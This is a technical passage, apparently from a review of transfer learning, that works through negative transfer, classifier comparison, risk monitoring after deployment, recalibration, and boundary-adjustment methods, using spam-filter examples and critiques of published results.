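Cherkaoui and colleagues directly estimate the transfer gain from pooling, which is positive when the source helps. They use ridge models, which are linear models with a penalty on large coefficients. The inputs are the target training sample, a batch of source examples, the noise level in each domain and about 50 further target examples for validation. The method first fits the source and target separately, then puts the fitted coefficients into a formula for the gain. This gives an estimate Δ̂ with variance V. The method accepts the source examples if

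Δ̂ − b − √(V(1 − δ)/δ) > 0,

where b corrects for bias from the penalty and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a false acceptance. The left side is a lower confidence bound, which means that the true gain is at least this large with probability 1 − δ or more. The null hypothesis is that the source brings no gain, so accepting the source requires evidence that it helps.

The bound is very conservative. At δ = 0.05, the estimated gain must be more than 4.4 standard deviations above zero, after the correction for bias. Cherkaoui and colleagues' experiments therefore use a looser rule, which leaves out b and requires a margin of only 0.01 standard deviations. This rule accepts almost any source with a positive estimated gain. In the formula above, the same margin corresponds to δ = 0.9999, so the looser rule has essentially no guarantee. The guarantee also applies to one given batch of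 source examples, but the full algorithm compares batches from several sources and takes the highest-scoring one, which favours batches whose gain it has overestimated.

A simple case shows what the method is trying to detect. For linear regression with no penalty, independent features of equal variance and a very large source, Cherkaoui and colleagues' approximation gives a gain per example of

σ²d/n_Q − ε²,

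where σ² is the variance of the target noise, taking each feature's variance as 1, and ε is the distance between the source and target coefficients. The first term is the target-only model's error from having too few examples, and the second is the error from borrowing the wrong coefficients. With 50 features and σ² = 1, the source helps at distances up to about 0.32 when there are 500 target examples, but only up to 0.10 when there are 5,000.

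In simulated regressions with 50 features and up to 10,000 source examples, the looser rule reduced the error when the source was close to the target and never did worse on average than the target-only model. As ε grew past about 0.5, the rule stopped using the source data. Results on real data were weaker. On Boston house prices, the rule avoided most of the harm from pooling but performed much like the target-only model.

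Cherkaoui and colleagues' method has a version for classification, but it brought little benefit. Plain pooling did best when the source was close to the target. When the source was different enough for pooling to do serious harm, the method and its competitors all performed about as well as the target-only model. Cherkaoui and colleagues suggest that reducing a numerical outcome to two labels adds uncertainty, much as heavy noise would. The classification bound also assumes that the user knows the probability of each label for the validation examples, which in practice the user would have to estimate too.

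### What a null result means

Tests of equality, and the tolerance tests of Liu and of Peng and colleagues, start from the hypothesis that the source is acceptable and reject it only on strong evidence. A few target labels rarely provide that evidence, so a harmful source is most likely to pass when target labels are scarce.

Suppose the provider compares two filters on 200 labelled messages, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the messages. If the source filter makes 1 percentage point more errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rate runs from about −3.4 to +5.4 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with 5 points of harm. If a much larger provider runs the same comparison on 40,000 messages and finds a difference of 0.4 points, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7 points. This harm is statistically significant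 but may be too small to matter.

To certify a source as harmless, the provider has to reverse the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is now that the source raises the target risk by at least some margin, say 2 points, and the provider accepts the source only if the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. This is called a non-inferiority test, while an equivalence test sets a margin on both sides. The source tested on 200 messages fails the non-inferiority test even though its difference was not significant, and the one tested on 40,000 passes even though its difference was significant.

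### How many labels a comparison needs

The most efficient way to compare two trained classifiers is to run both on the same target examples. Examples that both get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference between their error rates. Let ψ be the share of examples on which exactly one classifier is right, and D the difference between the error rates. To detect a difference of D with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the provider needs approximately

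n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − D²))² / D²

labelled examples. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for the 5% level and the 80% power.

Suppose exactly one of the two filters is right on 10% of messages, and their error rates differ by 3 percentage points. The target-only filter is then right and the source filter wrong on 6.5% of messages, and the reverse is true on 3.5%. By the formula, the provider needs about 870 labelled messages. If it tested the filters on two separate samples instead, and their error rates were 10% and 13%, it would need about 1,770 labelled messages in each sample.

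| Share with exactly one right | Difference in error | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 7,850 |
| 10% | 3 points | 870 |
| 10% | 5 points | 310 |
| 20% | 3 points | 1,740 |
| 20% | 10 points | 155 |

A new user who has marked a few dozen messages has far fewer than any of these numbers, and the messages used for testing must be separate from those used for training. A user with 870 spare labels could often use them to train a good target-only filter. With small samples, a provider can detect only large harm, but it can act on weaker evidence if it just wants to choose the better filter.

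With two possible labels, the provider can compare the filters using fewer labelled messages. When the filters disagree, exactly one is right, and the provider can find these disagreements without knowing the true labels. In the 3-point example, it could run both filters on 870 unlabelled messages and ask the user to label only the 87 or so on which they disagree. If the source filter is wrong on about 57 of these and right on about 30, the comparison is as informative as if the user had labelled all 870. This works only if the provider fixed both filters beforehand.

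### Monitoring a deployed classifier

Users may continue to supply labels after deployment, for example by correcting the filter's mistakes. The provider could test each new batch of labelled messages against the filter's known error rate, but repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the error rate has not changed, testing 20 independent batches at the 5% level gives a 64% probability of at least one false alarm.

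Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a sequential alternative in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). It raises an alarm only when a model's risk has increased significantly, not when the data change harmlessly. The provider computes a lower confidence bound on the running test risk, the model's average risk since deployment. The alarm is triggered when this bound exceeds the source risk, or the source risk plus a tolerance. The bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the provider can check it after every message without raising the probability of a false alarm above the chosen level. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applies this approach to models that keep adapting during use, and suggests that a rise in risk may be a reason to take the model offline and retrain it.

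*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes risk monitoring as betting against the hypothesis that the risk is still acceptable. Suppose the provider's filter errs on 10% of the existing users' mail, and the provider wants to detect a rise to 18%. The provider starts with imaginary wealth of 1. Each error multiplies the wealth by 0.18/0.10 = 1.8, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.82/0.90, or about 0.91. The provider raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. If every new message has an error probability of at most 10%, the wealth does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

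For Emil, with an error rate of 18%, this would take roughly 100 labelled messages. If the rate were 13% and the provider had bet on that figure, it would take about 650. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise shows that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

Detection can also be slow if the harm begins late. Suppose a filter errs on 5% of a user's first 1,000 messages and on 18% after that. The running average error rate passes 10% only after another 625 messages, even without statistical uncertainty. Change-detection methods such as backward confidence sequences are better suited to this case because they allow for a change at an unknown time.

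All these methods need target labels, but users may correct few of the filter's decisions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that needs fewer true labels because it combines them with predicted ones, and it still controls the probability of a false alarm.

An alarm shows that the risk is higher on the target than on the source, but this drop in performance isn't necessarily negative transfer. Among the users described earlier, Ana would eventually set off an alarm even though she should keep the provider's filter, and Ben would probably not set one off even though transfer is negative for him. To detect negative transfer, the provider would have to run a target-only filter in parallel and monitor the difference between the two filters' errors.

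## Adjusting the source classifier to the target boundary

A source classifier that is harmful when reused unchanged may still be useful after a correction. If the provider's filter blocks messages that score above 0.6 for promotional tone and a new user wants the cut-off at 0.5, only the boundary has to change. A few target labels may be enough to estimate that change, even when they are far too few to train a good filter from scratch.

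In papers, "calibration" can mean either of two corrections. Probability recalibration rescales a classifier's scores to match observed label frequencies, so that about 80% of the messages with a score of 80% are spam. Boundary adjustment changes which messages the classifier blocks, and it is the only one of the two that can reduce target risk.

### Temperature scaling and offsets

If a filter gives a message the probability p of being spam, the log-odds are s = ln[p/(1 − p)]. The filter blocks the message when p is above 0.5, which is when s is above 0. Many corrections replace s with

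a·s + b,

where a is a scale and b an offset.

Temperature scaling sets b to zero and a to the inverse of the temperature, which is positive. With a = 0.5, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a probability of 0.55 becomes 0.525. Since a positive multiple of s has the same sign as s, no probability crosses 0.5 and no decision changes. The filter's target risk and negative transfer gap therefore stay the same, however many target labels the provider used to choose a.

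*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made temperature scaling popular for neural networks, which tend to be overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the method to a statistical test from 1958. They also prove that it is the only correction linear in the scores that never changes a predicted label. This is an advantage when the classifier's decisions are good and only its confidence is wrong, but it means the method cannot help under boundary drift.

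Temperature scaling can also fail on small samples. The usual way to choose a is to minimise log loss on labelled examples. If the filter makes no mistakes on those examples, the loss keeps falling as a grows, and the fitted probabilities approach 0 and 1. A filter with a 10% error rate has a 35% chance of making no mistakes on ten messages. Mattei and Loureiro suggest capping a at 1.

An offset moves the threshold. Suppose the filter's log-odds are 10(x − 0.6), where x is the promotional score, and the new user's true log-odds are 10(x − 0.5).

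| Correction | New log-odds | Messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10(x − 0.6) | above 0.6 |
| Halve the log-odds | 5(x − 0.6) | above 0.6 |
| Add 1 | 10(x − 0.5) | above 0.5 |
| Reverse the sign | −10(x − 0.6) | below 0.6 |

Fitting a and b together is called Platt scaling, and it works well when the same distortion affects all inputs. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) examines how irrelevant text in a prompt changes the answers of LLaVA, a model that takes images and text. Undoing a fitted scale and offset raised accuracy by 3.2 to 7.9 percentage points on four benchmarks. Values of a and b fitted on one benchmark also improved accuracy on the other three.

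### What a single score cannot correct

An increasing transformation of the score keeps the messages in the same order, so if message A scores higher than message B, it cannot make the filter block B and deliver A. With several features, the points that share a score form a line or surface, and the transformation can only move the boundary from one of these to another, without rotating it.

Suppose messages have two features and are spread uniformly over a disc. The source filter scores each message by its horizontal position and blocks the right half. The new user's boundary also passes through the centre but is rotated by 30 degrees, and the user labels every message consistently with it. The filter is wrong on 30/180 of the messages, or 16.7%. Moving the threshold left or right increases the error, because most messages on any vertical line are spam in the right half and wanted in the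 left half.

If the rotation is 135 degrees, the filter is wrong on 75% of the messages. The best offset blocks everything or delivers everything, which is wrong on 50%. Reversing the sign of the score reduces the error to 25%, but the boundary is still vertical.

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, found cases where reversal helps language models classify text from a few labelled examples in the prompt. Many existing corrections for these models amount to an offset for each class. Gundem and colleagues also fit a scale for each class, which may be negative. On SST-5, a set of film reviews with five grades of sentiment, Qwen2-7B had an accuracy of 24% with eight examples. Offset-based corrections reached 25%, and the new method reached 44%. The fitted scale for "negative" relative to "very negative"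 was −0.19, so a stronger preference for one of these labels indicated that the other was more likely to be correct.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides a classifier's excess risk into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that it cannot. The best decision rule based on the score alone predicts label 1 wherever the true frequency of label 1 at that score exceeds a threshold, which is 1/2 when both kinds of error count equally. The excess risk that remains under this rule, called the grouping regret, arises because examples with the same score have different true probabilities of label 1. In the disc example with a 30-degree rotation, all of the 16.7% excess risk is grouping regret.

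In tests of six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve to the scores, improved decisions more than any of the more elaborate recalibration methods. Fine-tuning the last layer, or training a second model on the features and the score together, gave larger gains. These methods use the features, so they can separate examples that have the same score. An estimate of the grouping regret predicted the extra gain moderately well, while ordinary measures of calibration error barely predicted it.

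### Correcting for new class proportions

Under label shift, the class proportions alone determine the offset. If π_P and π_Q are the shares of spam in the source and the target, the target log-odds are the source log-odds plus

b = ln[π_Q/(1 − π_Q)] − ln[π_P/(1 − π_P)].

In the earlier example where the share of spam falls from a half to a fifth, b is −ln 4, or about −1.39. A provider that knows π_Q needs no target labels.

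This formula requires accurate source probabilities. Scaling the log-odds by a temperature changes no decisions by itself, but it can change them once an offset is added. In the earlier clinic example, the correct offset of −ln 9 lowers the error from 15.9% to 7.0%. If the clinic's model is overconfident and doubles all the log-odds, the same offset moves the threshold only half as far, and the error is 8.7%.

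When π_Q is unknown, unlabelled target data can supply an estimate. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, recommend the following steps:

1. Recalibrate the classifier on held-out source examples, using a temperature and an offset for each class.
2. Average the recalibrated probabilities over these examples to get the source proportions.
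3. Take the source proportions as a first guess for the target. Correct the predictions on the target examples accordingly, average them to get a better guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing.
4. Use the final proportions to correct each prediction.

The repeated guessing in step 3 dates from 2002. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood it maximises has no local peaks below the maximum. They also found that after temperature scaling alone, a class's average prediction still differed systematically from its true share, even on new source data. Step 2 guards against part of this problem. If it used the true label shares instead, a biased classifier could make the procedure estimate a change in proportions where none had occurred. On image datasets, including eye scans for diabetic damage, the complete procedure did better than two newer methods that require retraining.

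*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still relies on the assumption that the features within each class stay the same. When they don't, the correction can fail completely. Emil, from the previous section, has a boundary at 0.5, while the existing users' is at 0.6. His messages have the same features as theirs, so step 3 finds no change and returns an offset of zero. In fact, 50% of his mail is spam, compared with 42% of theirs. Even if the provider knew this, the formula would give an offset of only 0.32. The messages that the filter wrongly delivers have log-odds of −2.20, so it would still deliver them.

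### A linear adjustment of the log-odds

Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, let the correction depend on the features. Their model is

s_Q(x) = s_P(x) + c·T(x),

where s_P and s_Q are the true source and target log-odds, T(x) is a short list of quantities computed from the features, and c is a list of unknown coefficients. If T(x) is just the number 1, the correction is a constant offset, as under label shift. If T(x) includes the features themselves, the boundary can also rotate. For example, suppose the source log-odds are x₁ and the target log-odds are x₁ + 0.5x₂. The source boundary is vertical and the target boundary is tilted by about 27 degrees, and the correction needs only one coefficient, 0.5.

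The method first estimates the source log-odds, s_P, from the source data with any suitable model. It then fits a logistic regression to the target labels, keeping the estimated log-odds as a fixed term and estimating only c. The target data therefore have to determine only a few numbers, even if the source log-odds are a complicated function of many features.

Maity and colleagues prove that the excess risk is at most of order

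(r√(ln n_Q) + √(k/n_Q))^(1+α),

where r is the typical error in the estimated source probabilities, k is the number of coefficients in c, and α is the margin parameter from the minimax rates. They also prove that no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor when η_P is smooth but otherwise unrestricted. With three coefficients, 300 target labels, α = 1 and a source sample so large that r is negligible, the expression equals 0.01. The earlier target-only rate for two features and β = 1 gives 0.058, up to constants.

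The adjustment can fail in several situations:

- **The source data do not cover the target.** If the new user receives a kind of message that the existing users never get, the source log-odds there are a guess, and the correction starts from the wrong place.
- **T(x) has the wrong form.** For Emil, the true correction is 4.4 for scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and zero elsewhere. If T(x) contains only a constant and x, the best fit with unlimited labels is roughly 0.2 + 1.7x. This adds about 1.1 to log-odds of −2.2 at a score of 0.55, so the boundary stays at 0.6.
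- **T(x) has too many terms.** Each coefficient needs target labels, and with enough of them the method is no easier than training on the target alone.
- **There is no drift.** The fitted coefficients are then pure noise. Maity and colleagues show that no method can avoid this cost in general, because a learner cannot know that the correction is zero without estimating it. In their simulations, the unadjusted source model was slightly better when the domains were nearly the same.

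They applied the method to UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict who would die within ten years. The source was 233,810 participants who described themselves as White, and the target was 10,699 who described themselves as Asian, of whom about 250 died. The logistic model used 34 features and their 561 pairwise products. The adjustment refitted the coefficients of the 34 single features on the target and kept the source coefficients of the products. A second version started from a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and added a linear correction. The table gives results on Asian participants, in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it.

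| Model | Deaths identified | Survivors identified | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, source only | 68.0 | 77.5 | 72.8 | 76.9 |
| Logistic, target only | 64.0 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 75.1 |
| Logistic, adjusted | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Forest, source only | 50.0 | 84.2 | 67.1 | 81.4 |
| Forest, target only | 48.0 | 84.8 | 66.4 | 80.5 |
| Forest, adjusted | 82.0 | 70.1 | 76.1 | 81.4 |

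The adjusted models had the highest balanced accuracy, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. All six rates of identified deaths are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test set included about 50 deaths. If so, the adjusted logistic model identified 37 of them and the source model 34. Maity and colleagues report no standard errors for these figures.

The adjustment left the forest's AUC at 81.4, but the adjusted forest identified many more deaths and fewer survivors. Most of the gain therefore probably came from a lower threshold, which an offset alone could have provided. The ranking also depends on whether models are compared by balanced accuracy or error rate. The adjusted forest would misclassify roughly 30% of people and the target-only forest about 16%, while predicting that everyone survives would misclassify only 2.3%. Balanced accuracy is the more sensible measure for a rare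 outcome, but improving it is not the same as reducing target risk. The source-only models also had higher balanced accuracy than the target-only ones, so by that measure there was no negative transfer to correct.

### Moving the decision region

Wang and Ning leave the probabilities aside and move the boundary directly. Let G_P be the region of feature space where the source Bayes classifier predicts label 1, and G_Q the corresponding region for the target. They assume that a known kind of transformation, such as a translation or a rotation, nearly turns one into the other:

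G_Q ≈ h(G_P, θ*).

Here h is the transformation and θ* is a list of p unknown numbers, such as the distance and the angle. The symbol ≈ means that every point of each region is within a distance δ of the nearest point of the other, and that the same holds for the areas outside the two regions. Without the condition on the outside areas, a region with many narrow gaps could count as close to a solid one.

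For Emil, G_P is everything above 0.6, and translating it by −0.1 gives exactly G_Q, so δ is zero. His log-odds differ from the existing users' by a complicated function of x, but this does not matter because the model does not restrict how η_P and η_Q are related away from the boundary.

The method has five steps:

1. Train a support vector machine on the source data, using a Gaussian kernel so that the boundary can be curved. Call the region where it predicts label 1 the source region.
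2. Split the target sample at random into two halves.
3. On one half, find the values of θ for which the transformed source region makes the fewest errors.
4. On the same half, train a support vector machine without any source data.
5. On the other half, count the errors of the adjusted rule, the unadjusted source rule and the target-only rule, and keep the rule with the fewest.

Step 3 minimises the number of errors instead of a smoother loss because, with so few parameters, the rule that minimises a smooth loss may not make the fewest errors, as the linear correction for Emil showed. But the error count changes in jumps, which makes its minimum hard to find when there are many parameters. For one or two parameters, Wang and Ning use the Nelder–Mead method, a search that needs only the error count at each trial value. It may still stop at a value that is not the best.

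In Emil's case, the source contributes little, because shifting a single cut-off just gives another cut-off, which Emil's own labels could determine equally well. The method is more useful when the domains share a boundary with a complicated shape, because the source data then determine the shape and the target labels are needed only to position it.

### The error bound

Wang and Ning prove that, with high probability and up to constants, the excess risk of the final rule is at most

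min(A, e_Q) + n_Q^(−κ), where

A = e_P^(α_P/(1+α_P)) + δ^γ + min{(p ln n_Q / n_Q)^κ, ‖θ*‖}.

The exponent κ is (1 + α_Q)/(2 + α_Q), where α_P and α_Q are the margin parameters of the two domains. It lies between 1/2 and 1.

| Term | What causes the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| e_P^(α_P/(1+α_P)) | inaccurate source boundary | more source data |
| δ^γ | transformation of the wrong kind | a better choice of h |
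| (p ln n_Q / n_Q)^κ | estimating θ from target labels | more target labels, fewer parameters |
| ‖θ*‖ | leaving the source region where it is | nothing, as it depends on the drift |
| e_Q | target-only support vector machine | more target labels |
| n_Q^(−κ) | choosing among the three rules | more target labels |

The inner minimum in A reflects the choice between estimating the shift and ignoring it. If the true shift is tiny, the unadjusted source rule can be better than one moved by a badly estimated amount. The outer minimum reflects the option of using a rule trained on target data alone. The last term is the added error from choosing among the rules with a finite held-out sample.

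In the source term, e_P is the source classifier's excess risk on the source. Because e_P is below 1, the exponent makes the term larger. The larger term is needed because mistakes near the source boundary add little to the source risk if labels there are uncertain, but after the classifier is adjusted to the target boundary, those mistakes may fall where target labels are clear. The proof must therefore bound how many examples the source classifier gets wrong, not just how much those mistakes add to the source risk.

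The term δ^γ comes from a strip around the target boundary. The correctly transformed source region and the target region agree on every point further than δ from that boundary, so they can disagree only inside the strip. The exponent γ describes how quickly the error from this disagreement shrinks as the strip narrows. If labels change abruptly at the boundary, γ is 1, and halving δ halves the error. If η_Q passes through 1/2 at a steady rate, γ is 2, and halving δ divides the error by four.

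Neither n_P nor n_Q appears in δ^γ, so more data cannot reduce it. In the disc example, suppose the target boundary is rotated by 30 degrees but the provider allows only translations. No translation improves the rule, so it is wrong on 16.7% of messages even with unlimited labels from both domains. If the provider also allows rotations, the error goes to zero. With the wrong transformation, the final rule can avoid this lasting error only through e_Q, once the new user has supplied enough labels for the target-only machine to do better than the adjusted rule.

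In an example with ten features, suppose η_P and η_Q change at a steady rate across a flat boundary, so that α_P = α_Q = 1 and γ = 2, as in an illustration by Wang and Ning. The excess risk of a support vector machine then shrinks like n^(−1/7), and κ is 2/3. With 400 target labels, and leaving out constants, e_Q is 0.42, while estimating a single shift adds 0.06 and the final choice adds 0.02. The estimation error is much smaller with a shift because only one number has to be estimated, instead of a whole boundary in ten features.

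However, the source term in this example is n_P^(−1/14), which is 0.58 for 2,000 source examples. It falls below e_Q only when n_P exceeds n_Q², or 160,000, so the theorem guarantees an improvement over target data alone only with a source sample larger than that. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the method may do much better in practice.

### Simulations with moved and rotated boundaries

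In the simulations, the method did improve on the target-only machine with far fewer source examples. Wang and Ning used 2,000 source examples, 400 target examples and 5 features by default, and generated 320 datasets for each setting. They varied the number of features from 3 to 20 and the target sample from about 31 to 1,000. The features were spread uniformly between −3 and 3 in both domains. The main comparison had three designs:

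- a flat boundary that moves sideways, with labels drawn from a logistic model
- a flat boundary that moves sideways with added random noise
- a curved boundary that rotates by up to 120 degrees

For the flat boundary with five features, the two smallest positive shifts, 0.5 and 1, change the more probable label for about 3% and 5.5% of examples. The largest shift, 4, changes it for about 22%.

Wang and Ning compared their method with source-only, target-only and pooled support vector machines, the Transfer Around Boundary rule of Fan and colleagues, and Maity and colleagues' linear adjustment. They report that their method had the lowest error in most settings. Its advantage was largest when the source sample was much larger than the target sample, when there were many features, or when the boundary was curved. It did worse when a large shift left one class much rarer than the other in the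 target. The error rates are given in plots, not tables.

These designs favour the method. In the designs without noise, the target boundary is an exact translation or rotation of the source boundary, and the method searches over the right kind of transformation, so δ is zero. The noisy design departs from this only slightly. None of the three tests the method when it searches only over translations but the boundary has rotated, where the bound predicts a lasting error. Wang and Ning acknowledge that practitioners will rarely know the right transformation. They suggest starting with simple ones and keeping whichever has the lowest error on test data, which requires more target labels.

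The comparison with the linear adjustment is also less informative than it seems. In the design with logistic labels, the target log-odds equal the source log-odds plus a constant, so Maity and colleagues' model holds exactly with a single coefficient. The natural comparison would have been an adjustment with only an offset. Wang and Ning instead ran a version that refits all the interactions between features on the target data. With 20 features, this version has 190 pairwise products, and its estimates became unstable.

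### The earnings application

Wang and Ning's real-data example concerns rules for deciding who should receive a treatment, so it does not measure ordinary classification accuracy. The source is 15,992 people from the Current Population Survey, a survey of US households. The target is 180 people from the National Supported Work programme, a job-training experiment. The dataset included 445 programme participants, but Wang and Ning removed those who had received training, which the survey did not record. The "treatment" is having a high-school diploma, and the outcome is the logarithm of one plus earnings in 1978. The rule is used to decide, from a person's characteristics, whether a diploma would raise their earnings.

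The same algorithm applies because finding a good treatment rule is a weighted classification problem. The label is whether the person has a diploma, and the weight is the person's outcome divided by the estimated probability of their diploma status given their characteristics. A rule with a low weighted error agrees with the choices of people who did well, after adjusting for how common those choices were. The error bound also holds if these probabilities are known, but in the application Wang and Ning estimated them by logistic regression.

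They allowed the source boundary to move sideways and obtained these values for the target group:

| Rule | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Adjusted | 1.720 |
| Source only | 0.305 |
| Target only | −0.580 |

Wang and Ning label the values as mean log earnings, but the logarithm of one plus earnings is never negative, so its plain average cannot be −0.580. The values are probably weighted estimates of the gain over recommending a diploma to nobody. If so, higher values are still better, but they cannot be converted into average earnings.

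Wang and Ning do not report standard errors or confidence intervals, or say whether they evaluated the rules on people not used to fit them. Such estimates can be very noisy. Suppose a fifth of the 180 people have a diploma, and two-thirds of both those with and those without one earned about $5,000, which is 8.5 on the log scale. Each earner with a diploma then contributes 8.5/0.2 = 42.5 to the estimated gain from giving everyone a diploma, and each earner without one contributes −8.5/0.8 = −10.6. The standard error of the average is about 1.3, nearly as large as the reported difference of 1.4 between the adjusted and source-only rules.

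The causal interpretation is doubtful too. Nobody assigned diplomas at random, so the weights correct only for the recorded differences between people with and without diplomas. One recorded characteristic is years of schooling, which largely determines whether someone has a diploma. If the rules use years of schooling, the data contain hardly any pairs of similar people in which only one has a diploma, although the theory assumes that having and lacking a diploma are both reasonably likely for everyone.

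Even at face value, the example is not a case of negative transfer, since the unadjusted source rule has a higher value than the target-only rule. Cui, Su and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules Integrating Multi-Source Data*, handle posterior drift by choosing the treatment rule with the highest worst-case value over a range of possible target populations. This avoids assuming a particular transformation of the boundary, but the result depends on how wide a range the user allows.

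## Combining source and target classifiers

Even an adjusted source classifier can be worse than one trained on target data alone, and the email provider rarely knows in advance which will work better for a new user. The provider can train both and use some of the user's labels to choose between them or combine them.

### Choosing on held-out labels

The basic safeguard has three steps:

1. Split the target labels into a training set and a held-out set.
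2. Train several candidates without using the held-out labels. One is a target-only filter, and the others may be the source filter, a pooled filter or an adjusted filter.
3. Count each candidate's errors on the held-out labels and keep the one with the fewest.

Suppose there are M candidates and m held-out labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one candidate's held-out error differs from its target risk by more than t is at most 2e^(−2mt²). The probability that this happens to any of the M candidates is at most M times as large. Setting that probability equal to δ gives

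t = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2m)).

With three candidates, 100 held-out labels and δ = 0.05, t is √(ln 120 / 200), or about 0.155. So with 95% confidence, all three held-out errors are within 0.155 of the true risks. The chosen candidate's risk is then at most its held-out error plus t. Its held-out error is no higher than the best candidate's, which is at most the best candidate's risk plus t. The chosen candidate's risk therefore exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2t, or about 0.31.

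If the best filter errs on 10% of messages, this guarantees only that the chosen one errs on at most 41%. Reducing the margin from 0.31 to 0.02 would take about 24,000 held-out labels. Increasing the number of candidates from 3 to 100 only raises t from 0.155 to 0.20.

The typical loss is far smaller than the guarantee suggests, because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case and the argument behind the guarantee ignores that all candidates are tested on the same messages. Suppose two filters disagree on 10% of messages and their error rates differ by 3 percentage points. With 100 held-out labels, the provider picks the worse filter about 17% of the time, so it loses about 0.5 points on average. When the difference is larger, a wrong choice does more harm but is less likely. At this rate of disagreement, the average loss stays below about 0.6 points whatever the difference.

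### Faster rates when few messages are doubtful

Choosing becomes easier when good candidates rarely disagree with the Bayes classifier. In the gradual example, where η_Q(x) = x, a cut-off misplaced by s gives the less probable label to a share s of messages and has an excess risk of s². A candidate with an excess risk of 0.01 therefore disagrees with the Bayes classifier on 10% of messages, and one with an excess risk of 0.0001 on 1%. The random error in a comparison is roughly √(d/m), where d is the disagreement rate, so it shrinks as the candidates improve.

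For a general margin parameter α, a classifier with excess risk E disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a share of at most order E^(α/(1+α)). Setting E equal to the random error √(E^(α/(1+α))/m) and solving for E gives

m^(−(1+α)/(2+α)).

The exponent is 1/2 when α = 0, as in Hoeffding's inequality, rises to 2/3 when α = 1, and approaches 1 as α grows. The last term in Wang and Ning's bound, which comes from choosing among their three rules, has the same exponent.

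Fan and colleagues give a version with explicit constants. Let E* be the lowest excess risk among the candidates, and let C_α be the constant in the margin condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's excess risk is below

2E* + 64 C_α^(1/(2+α)) · (ln(2M/δ)/m)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

In the gradual example, α is 1 and C_α is 2. With three candidates and 100 labels, the second term is over 10, although no risk can exceed 1. It becomes smaller than Hoeffding's margin only with more than 100 billion labels. The margin condition explains why the loss shrinks faster, but this bound doesn't help a provider with a realistic number of labels.

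### Using the source near the target boundary

Held-out selection applies one candidate to every message. Fan and colleagues' Transfer Around Boundary (TAB) rule uses the target estimate for some messages and the source classifier for others. Let η̂_Q(x) be an estimate of η_Q(x) from target labels, f̂_P a classifier trained on source data, and τ a threshold. The rule is:

- If η̂_Q(x) is at least τ away from 1/2, predict the label that the target estimate favours.
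- Otherwise, predict f̂_P(x).

Suppose the target estimate is the share of spam among the 31 most similar messages that the user has labelled, and τ is 0.05. If 20 of the 31 are spam, the estimate is 0.645. This is 0.145 away from 1/2, so the rule blocks the message whatever the source classifier predicts. If 17 are spam, the estimate is 0.548, which is only 0.048 away, so the rule follows the source classifier. In that case, if 10 of the 31 most similar source messages are spam, the rule delivers the message. The rule follows the source classifier whenever 14 to 17 of the 31 target messages are spam.

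The threshold τ limits the damage from a bad source if the target estimate is always within τ of the true η_Q(x). When the estimate is more than τ from 1/2, it gives the correct label. When it is closer, η_Q(x) is within 2τ of 1/2, so a wrong guess raises the probability of error by at most 4τ. The share of such messages is at most of order τ^α, so the total excess risk is at most of order τ^(1+α), however bad the source is.

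In the gradual example, a source with every label reversed has an excess risk of 0.50 if the provider uses it alone. If the provider uses it in TAB, with τ = 0.05 and a target estimate this accurate, the source can affect only messages with η_Q between 0.4 and 0.6, so the excess risk is at most 0.02.

TAB can still cause negative transfer near the target boundary, where a wrong source classifier makes it do worse than its target estimate alone. Consider a message with η_Q(x) = 0.55 whose 31 neighbours have about the same probability of being spam. The target estimate alone blocks it about 71% of the time. If the source classifier is right about this message, TAB blocks it when at least 14 neighbours are spam, which happens about 90% of the time. If the source is wrong, TAB blocks it only when at least 18 are spam, which happens about 44% of the time.

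### Setting the threshold

At τ = 0 the rule never uses the source, and above 1/2 it always does. In theory, τ should be proportional to the typical error of the target estimate, multiplied by the logarithm of the larger sample size. Fan and colleagues suggest three practical methods:

- **Rule of thumb.** Choose a value between 0.5/√n_Q and 1/√n_Q. For 200 target labels, this means between 0.035 and 0.071.
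- **Formula based on the model.** For a nearest-neighbour estimate with k neighbours, use 0.2 ln(n)/√k, where n is the larger of the two sample sizes.
- **Counting errors.** Try a list of thresholds and keep the one with the fewest errors on target labels. One pass through the data is enough, because raising τ slightly changes the prediction only for messages whose estimates lie between the old and new thresholds.

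The first two methods can give very different thresholds. With 31 neighbours and 1,000 source examples, the formula gives about 0.25, five times the 0.05 that Fan and colleagues used in their simulations. In the nearest-neighbour simulations, η_Q always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.25 the source classifier would determine nearly every prediction.

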